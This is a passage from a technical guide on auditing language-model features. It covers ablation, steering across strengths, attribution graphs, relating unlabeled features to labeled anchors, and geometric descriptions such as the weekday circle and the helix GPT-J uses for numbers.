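When later features can respond to the ablation, the logit falls by only 0.2. Freezing them shows that the feature's direct contribution is 1.2. The first figure is the effect of removing the feature from the model, and the second is what the feature contributes while it is there. The auditor should report both, since the 0.2 alone could suggest that the feature hardly matters, and check which features start firing after the ablation.

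A feature's effect also depends on which other features are active. Suppose a later feature adds 2 to a logit whenever at least one of two earlier features fires. If both fire, ablating either one changes nothing, but ablating both lowers the logit by 2. If the later feature instead fires only when both do, ablating either one lowers the logit by 2, and adding the two results would count the effect twice. An auditor who finds no effect should therefore try ablating the feature together with others that fire on the same inputs. Nobody can test every combination in a dictionary of millions of features, so a single ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant.

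### Steering over a range of strengths

Ablation shows what a feature contributes on inputs where it fires, while steering can also show what it would do on other inputs. The auditor should steer at several strengths, such as half, one, two and five times the highest activation seen in the corpus, and plot the effect against the strength. Steering along a random direction by the same amount shows how much of the effect would come from any disturbance of that size.

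Strong steering can produce behavior that the feature never causes in ordinary use. Suppose the feature's highest natural activation is 4, and a later feature responds only when the first exceeds 5. Steering the first feature to 20 would activate the later one strongly, and the auditor might then attribute to the first feature a behavior that the steering created.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tests how well the effects of small changes predict the effects of large ones. It uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if the activity moved slightly in a given direction. In GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, these estimates closely matched the effects of small steering steps. When the researchers steered by a latent's highest observed activation, the estimates still correctly predicted the direction of the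 change for nearly all the latents. At five times that strength, the actual effect per unit of steering differed from the estimate by more than half for most of them. Results from very strong steering therefore poorly predict what a feature does at its natural strength, and vice versa.

The choice of test inputs can also mislead. Steering a feature on an opening such as "I think" shows what the feature can make the model write, even if the feature never fires there by itself. This matters if someone might steer the deployed model, but the auditor should report it separately from the effects on inputs where the feature fires naturally.

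### When association and effect come apart

Researchers often choose to study the features whose activations best predict a behavior. Guo and colleagues tested whether these features also have the most effect. They ranked latents by how strongly each was associated with the model's answers, using a statistical method that allows for correlations between latents. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed this probability, even though it altered the model's activity four times as much as ablating the 23rd-ranked latent. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised the probability to 0.403, so that latent had been making the correct answer less likely.

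They chose this example afterward because it showed a contrast, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. To see why it can happen, suppose two features always have the same activation in the auditor's corpus, but the output depends only on the second. Both features predict the output perfectly, yet ablating the first does nothing. More text of the same kind will not reveal the difference, since the two activations will still match. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that, without further assumptions about the model, observed activations and outputs alone cannot establish the effect of changing the activity in a direction in which it never varies in the data.

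They also compared predictions with the results of ablating single latents. Where ablation had an effect, gradients predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model. A linear fit between a latent's activation and the output was right in only 17 to 35 percent. It scored below 50 percent partly because it used only the last token, so it predicted no change for latents that fired only earlier in the text, and the researchers counted those predictions as wrong. A better fit would probably narrow the gap.

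Sets of latents chosen by gradient also had larger ablation effects on held-out prompts than sets chosen by correlation, in every combination of model and task. They had larger effects than sets chosen by the more sophisticated statistical ranking in three of the four models. An auditor with access to the weights can therefore use gradients to decide which features to ablate first. But gradients can miss effects that appear only after a large change, so an estimate near zero doesn't justify skipping a feature that matters to the safety claim.

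### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features affect one another on a single prompt. To build one, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) first trained a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its features reproduce the output of the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. When the researchers replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with the transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. They had excluded the easiest prompts from this test.

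To match the original model on one particular prompt, they then add back the transcoder's errors and freeze the attention patterns and normalization. The result has exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, and the direct effects between its features are simple to calculate. If a feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and a connection of strength $w_{s\to t}$ to a later feature $t$, its contribution is

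$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

The contributions to a feature add up to its total input, like the 2.0, 0.6 and 0.4 in the apology example. The graph uses these contributions to link tokens, features and possible outputs. It also has error nodes for activity that the transcoder did not explain. A full graph can have millions of links, so the researchers keep only the parts that most influence the output. This typically removes about 90 percent of the nodes and 20 percent of the explained behavior.

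One graph shows how the model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path led from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and another led from Jordan's name to basketball features. Suppressing the features at the start of either path affected the answer strongly but the other path much less. This supports the graph's depiction of the two paths as parallel.

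The links are hypotheses about the original model, because the transcoder may reach the same output in a different way. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated features, the graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. Predictions were fairly accurate one layer after an intervention but became much worse over many layers. Many of the researchers' checks used strong interventions, such as reversing the sign of an activation that is never naturally negative. The researchers also often picked the range of layers that gave the largest effect, so these checks are better evidence of a link's direction than of its size.

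Error nodes can hide the part of a graph that an auditor most needs to see. In one trace of why a model refused a scrambled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had set off the refusal. An auditor should report how much of a feature's input comes from error nodes, and treat a high share as a failure to explain the feature.

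Freezing attention also leaves part of the model's computation unexplained. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph showed that a feature on the correct option led the model to answer "B", but not how the model had identified that option as correct. The graph also normally leaves out inactive features, which can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features that would otherwise make the model say it can't answer. To find suppressed features like these, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the made-up "Michael Batkin".

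Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in more depth. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later worked with researchers from several organizations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, to replicate and extend it. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* builds these graphs for models that already have transcoders, and lets users set features to chosen values and see how the output changes. Auditors who start from a sparse autoencoder latent may find that the transcoder has no matching feature. They can still ablate the latent and see which transcoder features respond, but the graph won't explain the latent itself.

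### Recording the causal role

A useful record includes the inputs, the intervention and the measured result. For the invented apology feature, the auditor might report that it fired on 400 held-out texts from a named corpus. Ablating it at every position, with activations in later layers allowed to change, lowered the logit of "instead" by a median of 0.9, compared with 0.05 when similar features were ablated. The record would also include the spread of the results, the direct effect, the range of steering strengths and the share of the feature's input that came from error nodes.

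Another auditor could repeat these tests and confirm the measurements for the same model, inputs and interventions without agreeing on what the feature means. A feature for apologies and one for polite language could produce the same measurements. Whether the measured effect is small enough to accept is a separate question, and answering it does not require choosing between the two labels.

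## Placing the feature among other features

An auditor who cannot tell whether a feature responds to apologies or to polite language can still find out which other features it resembles, which ones it fires with, and whether it is a special case of a broader one. If those other features have reliable labels, they can serve as reference points. The features and the relations between them make up a feature graph. This graph can also include the causal links from an attribution graph, but finding similarity, joint firing and hierarchy requires only dictionaries and some text.

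### Similarity, joint firing and hierarchy

The usual measure of similarity between features $i$ and $j$ is the cosine of the angle between their decoder directions:

$$\cos(i,j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|}$$

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the absolute value to match latents across dictionaries, which counts opposite directions as similar. An auditor describing a feature should keep the sign, because opposite directions push the model's activity in opposite ways.

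It is fairer to compare a cosine of 0.2 between two features with the cosines between other features in the same dictionary than with those between random directions. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, but features are not spread evenly. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *The Geometry of Concepts* that the directions in a dictionary for this model vary much more along some axes than along others.

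For joint firing, the auditor counts the passages in which both features fire, $n_{ij}$, and divides by the number in which feature $i$ fires, $n_{ii}$:

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_{ii}}$$

Suppose that in 100,000 passages, a feature for Scottish court cases fires in 100, a feature for court cases in general fires in 1,000, and both fire in 90. The general feature then fires in 90 percent of the passages where the Scottish one does, compared with 1 percent of all passages. The Scottish feature fires in only 9 percent of the passages where the general one does.

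Li and colleagues compared several measures that give one number per pair of features. The phi coefficient, which is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that always fire together, matched the geometry best. It is 0.28 for this pair. Another measure, the share of passages in which both features fire or neither does, is 99 percent. It would be almost as high if the two never fired together, because neither fires in most passages.

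The size of the passage matters too. Li and colleagues counted features as firing together if both had an activation above 1 somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens. This mostly captures shared subject matter. Counting only features that fire on the same token is stricter, but it can miss relations because of absorption, as when the latent for words starting with L stays off on "lion".

Hierarchy links connect a general feature in a small dictionary to more specific ones in a large dictionary. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives the example of a small dictionary with latents for circle, square, red, blue and green. A larger dictionary may have a latent for each combination, such as "blue square", so that one latent fires instead of two. To find the parents of a latent in the large dictionary, the auditor runs both dictionaries on the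 same text. A parent is a latent in the small dictionary that has a similar direction and fires almost everywhere the child does, but also elsewhere.

If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and contribute equally to "blue square", then "blue square" has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with each. That is just above 0.7, a common cutoff for treating two latents as the same feature, so an apparent match may be a parent. "Blue square" also has two parents, so the links don't form a simple tree. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, instead use concept lattices, in which one concept can fall under several others.

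Matryoshka autoencoders try to build the hierarchy into one dictionary by training nested groups of latents, with the most general features in the first group. In Grindrod's sample from one such autoencoder, the most general group included a latent labeled as error handling in just-in-time compilation, a programming technique, while the most specific group included one for the word "the". The automatic labels may be wrong, but auditors should still use firing counts to confirm that a latent is a parent.

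### Stating the difference and testing it

The auditor first lists the nearest features with well-tested labels, measuring nearness by both cosine similarity and how often the features fire together. Researchers who extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero similarly linked them to concepts with established names. The auditor then compares inputs where the unlabeled feature fires with inputs where only its neighbors fire, and writes down a difference to test on held-out inputs.

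In an invented case, the nearest labeled features are for refusals and apologies, and the auditor proposes that the unlabeled feature fires when the refusal feature does and the apology feature does not. These are the results on 10,000 held-out texts:

| Refusal feature | Apology feature | Texts | Texts on which the unlabeled feature fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | Does not fire | 200 | 160 |
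| Fires | Fires | 300 | 15 |
| Does not fire | Fires | 250 | 10 |
| Does not fire | Does not fire | 9,250 | 37 |

The described feature fires on 80 percent of the 200 texts the statement selects. Those texts contain 72 percent of the feature's 222 firings, and the other 62 remain unexplained. The refusal feature alone would select 500 texts, and the described feature fires on only 35 percent of those, so stating the difference makes the description much more precise.

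An analogy can also express a difference. Li and colleagues looked for groups of four features in which the step from the first to the second has the same direction as the step from the third to the fourth, as with Austria and Vienna, and Switzerland and Bern. Their first search among autoencoder features found mostly noise. When they turned to the model's own activations, irrelevant properties such as word length had obscured the pattern, and removing these properties made it much clearer. However, they relied on word pairs whose relation they already knew, and an auditor with an unlabeled feature does not have such pairs.

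### Defining a term by its role

Scientists have a similar problem when they introduce a word like "electron" for something nobody has observed directly. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed replacing such words with variables. If $T[\tau]$ is a theory that uses the new term $\tau$, its Ramsey sentence is

$$\exists x\, T[x]$$

which means that at least one thing fits the theory. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, added that the new term names whatever fits, provided that exactly one thing does. If nothing fits, as with phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, the term names nothing. Lewis treats a term that several things fit in the same way.

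For an unlabeled feature, the theory could be a list of its cosines and joint-firing rates with labeled features. The auditor can search the dictionary for every feature that fits the list. If two fit, the list needs more detail to identify the feature. But as Lewis points out, a stronger theory is also more likely to fit nothing. For example, only one latent may have a cosine of exactly 0.553 with the refusal feature, and there may be none after retraining. Dozens may have a cosine between 0.3 and 0.7.

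The method works only because the theory also contains terms that people already understand. In a feature graph, these are the labels of the landmarks and the names of the relations.

### Newman's objection

*Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) examines what is left without such terms. Bertrand Russell had argued that we can know nothing about the physical world beyond our perceptions except its structure. Two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members so that members of the first system are related exactly when their partners in the second are. For example, a group of people, some of whom know each other, has the same structure as a drawing with a dot for each person and a line between each pair of acquaintances.

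Newman objected that any collection with the right number of members can have any given structure, because we can define a relation by listing the pairs it connects. So if we know only that some relation produces the structure, we know only how many members the collection has. By the same argument, a graph of 16,384 features with unexplained links would describe 16,384 grains of sand equally well.

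One possible reply is to allow only real relations, not invented lists of pairs. Newman answered with an example of four objects named a, α, β and γ. A list that pairs a with each of the others looks arbitrary, but "has a name from a different alphabet" is a real relation that connects exactly the same pairs. He concluded that we must know directly what the relation is.

*The Newman Objection to Ramsey-Sentence Structuralism, II* (2013), a blog post, applies the objection to Ramsey sentences. According to the post, a Ramsey sentence is true as long as the theory fits the observations and the right number of unobserved things exist. Lewis can avoid the objection because he keeps the meaning of familiar relations such as "bigger than" fixed even when they apply to unobserved things.

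An auditor is in a similar position to Lewis, since cosine and joint firing are specific relations that anyone can measure. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes knowing only how many things there are from knowing how they are related without knowing what they are. He considers the second kind of knowledge far from trivial, and Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, also denies that Newman showed structural claims to be uninformative. An unlabeled feature graph provides this second kind of knowledge. An auditor can use it to tell features apart, but also needs to know what makes them fire.

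### How many labeled anchors

In a chain of three unlabeled features, A–B–C, only B has two links, so its position identifies it. A and C each have one link, to B, and swapping them leaves the graph unchanged, so no description that uses only links can distinguish them. An anchor, which is a labeled feature used as a landmark, can distinguish them only if it is in the right place. If the auditor learns that A is an apology feature, C can be described as the end that is not the apology feature. Learning what B responds to would not help, because A and C are related to B in the same way.

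A chain of any length needs only one anchor, at an end. A hub with ten otherwise identical features around it needs nine, and a graph without symmetry needs none. Exact symmetry is unlikely in a real dictionary because the links have measured strengths, so most features could probably be identified from their links alone. But B could also be identified without an anchor, and its position didn't show what makes it fire.

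One way to judge whether there are enough anchors is to calculate how much of the feature's direction they account for. If the refusal and apology features are perpendicular, and the unlabeled feature has cosines of 0.55 and 0.48 with them, they account for $0.55^2 + 0.48^2 \approx 0.53$ of its squared length. The two anchors do not cover the remaining 47 percent. Adding anchors almost always reduces the remainder, even if they have nothing to do with the feature, so a small remainder alone does not show that the anchors describe the feature well.

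The auditor can find a reasonable number of anchors by practicing on features with well-tested labels. They hide the labels, describe each feature only by its anchors, and ask readers to predict when it fires on held-out inputs. They then add anchors until the predictions stop improving. The number may differ between parts of the dictionary, so the practice features should come from the same part as the unlabeled feature.

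### Whether neighbors have related meanings

Anchors help only if features with similar directions also respond to similar things. Li and colleagues tested this on about 16,000 latents from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They grouped latents that tended to fire together, without looking at their directions, and then checked whether each group's directions occupied their own region. With two groups, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split mainly into short messages and dialogue, and scientific papers.

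The groups matched clusters based on direction better than chance by 954 standard deviations. A classifier that predicted a latent's group from its direction also beat the same test on random directions by 74 standard deviations. These figures rule out chance, but they do not measure how closely meaning follows direction, since even a weak pattern can produce large figures across 16,000 latents. The regions are also so broad that knowing a feature is in the code and mathematics region narrows down the kind of document it fires on, but not what in the document makes it fire.

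Several neighboring latents may represent parts of one thing. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds that autoencoders split continuous structures in a model's activity across many local, partly redundant features, and recommends studying such features in groups. If a model represented the time of day as a loop, for example, one latent might fire from about five to eight in the morning and another from seven to ten. Looking for a separate concept to match each range would be of little use, because each latent would cover only part of the loop.

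### Describing a neighborhood

Groups may also help with features that do not reappear when the dictionary is retrained. In the toy dictionary with three directions 120 degrees apart, a second training run might produce the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees. Each latent's best match in the other run would then have a cosine of 0.5, so none would count as reappearing, even though both dictionaries cover the same plane.

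Gerasimov and colleagues created this situation deliberately, using artificial data made from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 spread throughout the space and 20 lying in a single plane. When they trained autoencoders from different seeds, latents for the 80 directions reappeared almost every time, while those for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane was easier to recover than the directions in it. The same may be true in GPT-2, where the unstable latents cover much the same region in every run.

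When a single feature keeps changing between runs, it may be better to describe its neighborhood. The auditor collects the feature's nearest latents from several runs, then studies what makes any of them fire and what happens when all of them are ablated together. To check whether the neighborhood recurs, the auditor can measure the fraction of the feature's squared length that lies in the space spanned by its nearest latents from another run. In the rotated toy dictionary, the fraction is 100 percent, even though no single latent matches the feature. The same calculation for random directions gives the fraction expected by chance.

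The GPT-2 result gives only limited support for this. The unstable latents effectively occupied 59 to 65 percent of the model's dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for the stable ones. Knowing that a feature lies in a region that large tells the auditor little about that feature. Smaller neighborhoods may recur too, but the auditor has to test this case by case. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that their artificial example does not prove that all unstable features arise in this way.

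### Are relations all there is to a feature's meaning?

Some philosophers go further and hold that a word's meaning consists in its relations to other words, a view called holism. Grindrod argues that language models embody a form of it, because they represent words with similar meanings close together. Sparse autoencoders seem to challenge this, since the meaning of "king" might be a sum of basic features such as "royal" and "masculine". Grindrod replies that real features do not look like basic parts of meaning. A random sample of 25 feature labels from Gemma 2 2B included air conditioning systems and sports injuries, and larger dictionaries tend to have even more specific features. Grindrod therefore treats features, like words, as units in the same network of similarities.

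The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that two words may be close in one space and far apart in another, with no principled way to choose between the spaces. Grindrod answers by comparing lists of nearest neighbors instead of coordinates, so that a word has the same meaning in two spaces to the extent that it has the same neighbors. This works for words because their spelling identifies them in both spaces. Features in two dictionaries have no shared names, so the auditor would have to match the neighbors first, and matching those by their neighbors would be circular. The auditor needs some features that can be matched independently, for example by the inputs that activate them.

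A larger dictionary poses another problem for holism about features. It might surround an old latent with ten new ones without changing the old latent's direction, when it fires or what it does. The latent's list of neighbors would be completely different, but it would be odd to conclude that its meaning had changed.

Another difficulty, which Grindrod raises, is that a network needs separate nodes, but there is always another direction between any two, so the number of possible features is infinite. Grindrod responds that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning. That is plausible for such unrelated concepts, but less so for neighboring latents that divide up a continuous structure. Human intuition about which meanings are possible is also a poor guide to concepts that people lack. An auditor can still use a feature's position as evidence of what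 it responds to, because that does not require holism to be true.

### When a neighbor has the wrong label

Another auditor with the same model, dictionaries and text can verify the feature's position by recomputing every cosine and firing count and checking that only one feature fits the description. Any conclusion about what the feature responds to also depends on the anchors' labels. If each of five labels independently has a 90 percent chance of being right, there is about a 59 percent chance that all five are right. The errors may not be independent, though, because a labeler that overlooks grammar will probably do so throughout the neighborhood.

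A held-out test that uses the anchors' activations will not reveal a wrong label. Suppose the apology feature in the earlier example really responds to any polite language. The numbers in the table would not change, but a reader would expect the unlabeled feature to fire on a polite refusal without an apology. Both anchors fire on that text, so the unlabeled feature probably won't. The auditor should repeat the test with texts that people chose using the ordinary meaning of the labels. If the statement passes with activations but fails with these texts, at least one of the labels is probably wrong.

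The error spreads further if the auditor then uses the newly described feature as an anchor for another one. If each description has a 90 percent chance of being right, a chain of four has only a 66 percent chance of containing no mistake. It is safer to use only anchors whose labels have passed tests on their own inputs. The auditor should also record which descriptions depend on each anchor, and review all of them if the anchor's label is corrected.

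## Describing the feature with mathematics or geometry

Some features without an everyday name have an exact description as an angle, a frequency, a curve or a set of probabilities. The best-known example is the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, an open model from the company Mistral, place the seven days in order around a circle in activation space. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, day $d$ sits at the angle $2\pi d/7$, and its coordinates in the plane of the circle are

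$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{7}\right)$$

If the days of the week are points spaced evenly around a circle, going forward one day is a seventh of a turn. With Monday as 0 and Friday as 4, four days after Friday is (4 + 4) mod 7. The remainder when 8 is divided by 7 is 1, which is Tuesday.

Naming any single direction in this plane would be arbitrary. The first coordinate is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. A labeler might call it "around Monday", but the first axis could just as well point toward Thursday. The coordinates also depend on each other: if the first is 0.62, the second must be either 0.78 or −0.78. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. By this definition, the circle is irreducible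 and should be described as a whole.

Engels and colleagues found such circles by grouping latents with similar decoder directions and looking at the activity that each group reconstructed. They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. They took the five directions in which the activity at the day's token varies most (its top principal components) and fitted a linear map from these to the circle. They then moved the day's point on the circle to another day's angle and replaced the rest of the activity at that token with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activity. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

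GPT-2 has the circle too, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, compared with 31 for Mistral. A model can therefore have the right geometry without being able to calculate with it.

### Addition as rotation

Researchers had already seen addition by rotation in small networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that had learned modular addition. In this task, sums start again from 0 when they reach a fixed number, which *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) gives as 113. Earlier work had found circles in networks trained on this task, which suggested looking for waves, so Nanda and colleagues used the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves of different frequencies.

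At one frequency, the network represents the number $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ is how many times the numbers wind around the circle. It can then combine two numbers with the identity

$$\cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb) = \cos(w(a+b))$$

and a similar one for the sine. Each possible answer $c$ gets a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum. With $k = 1$, the answers on either side score 0.998 instead of 1, so one frequency gives a very small margin. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens it, because wrong answers that score well at one usually score badly at another.

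Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by analyzing the weights and activations and by ablating individual frequencies. The frequency describes such a component much better than a label like "numbers", which would fit every component in the network.

### A helix for ordinary numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for similar patterns in general language models. They ran GPT-J, an open model, on the numbers from 0 to 360 and took the Fourier transform of its activity. It had strong peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. From 0 to 99, the activity also moved steadily along a line. They added a period of 100, partly because it was prominent and partly because people write numbers in base 10. The resulting formula for the activity at the number $a$ is

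$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]^T$$

where linear regression gives the matrix $C$. The shape is a generalized helix, because the point goes around four circles while it moves along a line. The number 37 is at 180 degrees on the circle with period 2, 144 on the one with period 5, 252 on the one with period 10 and 133 on the one with period 100. The circle with period 10 identifies the last digit, while the line and the slowest circle give the approximate size.

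To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, the researchers gave it an addition problem and replaced the activity at one of the numbers with the activity the formula gives for a different number. They measured how much this raised the logit of the new correct answer, and compared the helix with other ways to compress the activity.

| What replaced the activity | Rise in logit, addition | Rise in logit, multiplying by 1.5 |
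|---|---|---|
| The model's full activity | 8.34 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 5.16 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 4.85 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 4.84 |

On addition problems, the helix performed better than the principal components, although both used nine dimensions and the principal components can take any shape. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula cannot fit just any arrangement of the numbers. On multiplication problems, the principal components did better, which suggests that the model also uses something the helix leaves out. An equation that describes a feature well in one task may therefore be incomplete in another.

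### A curve for the length of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters have appeared since the last break. An attribution graph showed one feature that fired between about 35 and 55 characters into a line and another that fired between 45 and 65. The researchers then found ten such features with overlapping ranges. Someone who saw only the top examples for one of them, without the line breaks, would probably find no pattern in the words.

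The overlap suggested that the features were pieces of a single curve. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's activity for each character count. These averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95 percent of their variance.

A linear probe alone would have wrongly suggested a straight line. The probe, which predicts the count from a weighted sum of the activity, explained 98.5 percent of the variance, but that result is consistent with either a straight line or a curve that mostly advances in one direction. The curve lets the model keep 150 counts apart without making the activity for large counts enormous. The model can also rotate the curve. One attention head rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which lets the model detect that the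 end of the line is near.

To check that the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters. They subtracted the average activity for 42 and added the average for another count, changing only the six dimensions of the curve. This changed whether the model broke the line. Ablating those dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

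### Beliefs as points in a triangle

In the cases so far, researchers got the idea for the form by looking inside a network. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted it beforehand from the process that generated the training data. Such a process moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An ideal observer can't see the current state but can assign a probability to each possible one, and this set of probabilities is called a belief state.

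One example process repeats three steps forever: a 0, a 1 and a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An observer who starts at an unknown point gives each step a 1/3 probability of being next. If the observer sees a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit. The next step is therefore the random digit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If a 0 follows, the next step is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The chance that the next token is 0 is now 1/2, as it was at the start, but the observer knows more about what comes later.

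In general, if $\eta$ is the list of probabilities and the matrix $T^{(x)}$ gives the chance of each move that emits the token $x$, the new belief state after seeing $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where the denominator, in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle. For a process called Mess3, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

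Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on tokens from Mess3, used linear regression to look for the triangle in its 64-dimensional activity, and found the predicted fractal. A fit to 20 percent of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80 percent. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the points collapsed to the center. For another process, distances between beliefs explained 95 percent of the variance in distances between the network's representations, compared with 31 percent for distances between next-token probabilities. They had to combine the activity of all layers to get this result.

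However, the paper did not test whether the network uses these points to update its beliefs, so the evidence for this form is weaker than for the line-length curve. Later work has mostly extended the geometry:

- *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found a different fractal in the middle of a network trained on Mess3 and explained how attention produces it. The belief formula would be the wrong description there.
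- *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that networks represent independent hidden processes in perpendicular subspaces, which takes far fewer dimensions than representing every combination.
- *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) recovered beliefs about two processes that influence each other, explaining at least 99.2 percent of the variance.
- *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies language models that researchers did not train for the purpose. It finds curved representations of their beliefs and argues that interventions should follow the curves, but it covers only numerical settings.

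### Fitting and testing a form

An auditor who suspects that an unlabeled feature belongs to a shape like these needs inputs in which one quantity takes known values while everything else varies. Gurnee and colleagues did this by wrapping the same prose at many widths. The auditor then averages the activity for each value and keeps only a few principal components, because a fit in too many dimensions can be good by chance. With seven weekday averages and five components, a linear map would explain an average of 83 percent of the variance in the circle's coordinates even if the auditor assigned the days to angles at random. With two components, it would explain 33 percent. Repeating the fit with shuffled values shows how good a fit to expect by chance.

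The auditor should also fit rival forms. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) presents a method for scoring how well circles, semicircles, lines, logarithmic lines and separate clusters match a model's activity. The scores are often so close that it is hard to choose between them. Testing on held-out data can help if the auditor holds out whole values, such as every third character count, rather than some sentences for each value. Otherwise, a formula that only reproduces each value's average will pass.

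The last step is to steer the model along the fitted shape. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, drew a smooth curve through the average activations for each weekday in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering along the curve from one day to another moved the model's answers through the days in order, while steering in a straight line between the same two points made probability jump between days that are not neighbors. They found the same contrast for months, letters and ages. For ages, distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.999 with distances between the model's output distributions, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances.

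A smooth result can still be misleading. Wurgaft and colleagues steered in layer 28, close to the output. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steered the same model in layer 2 and found that the output changed little near each weekday and quickly between weekdays. This suggests that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, and the arcs between them exist only in the fitted curve.

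Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the arcs between days represent anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the point toward Sunday, as if the angle included the time of day. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times moved the point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days mostly moved the point toward the center, not around the edge.

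The weekday equation is therefore well supported for the whole numbers from 0 to 6, but not for 2.5. A quantity that varies continuously, such as color, might behave differently. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how reliably low sensitivity to steering identifies a model's natural states.

### Good geometry that the calculation does not use

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The model arranges the months in a circle, but it doesn't get the answer by rotating halfway around. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activity from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the expected sum in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100,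 and it never answered with a month. When they copied from an addition problem into a month question, the model converted the sum to a month.

The model does the addition at the last token in layer 18, using waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary numbers but not months. The researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25. They also found 28 neurons that the model uses for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. Setting these neurons to zero reduced its accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 percent.

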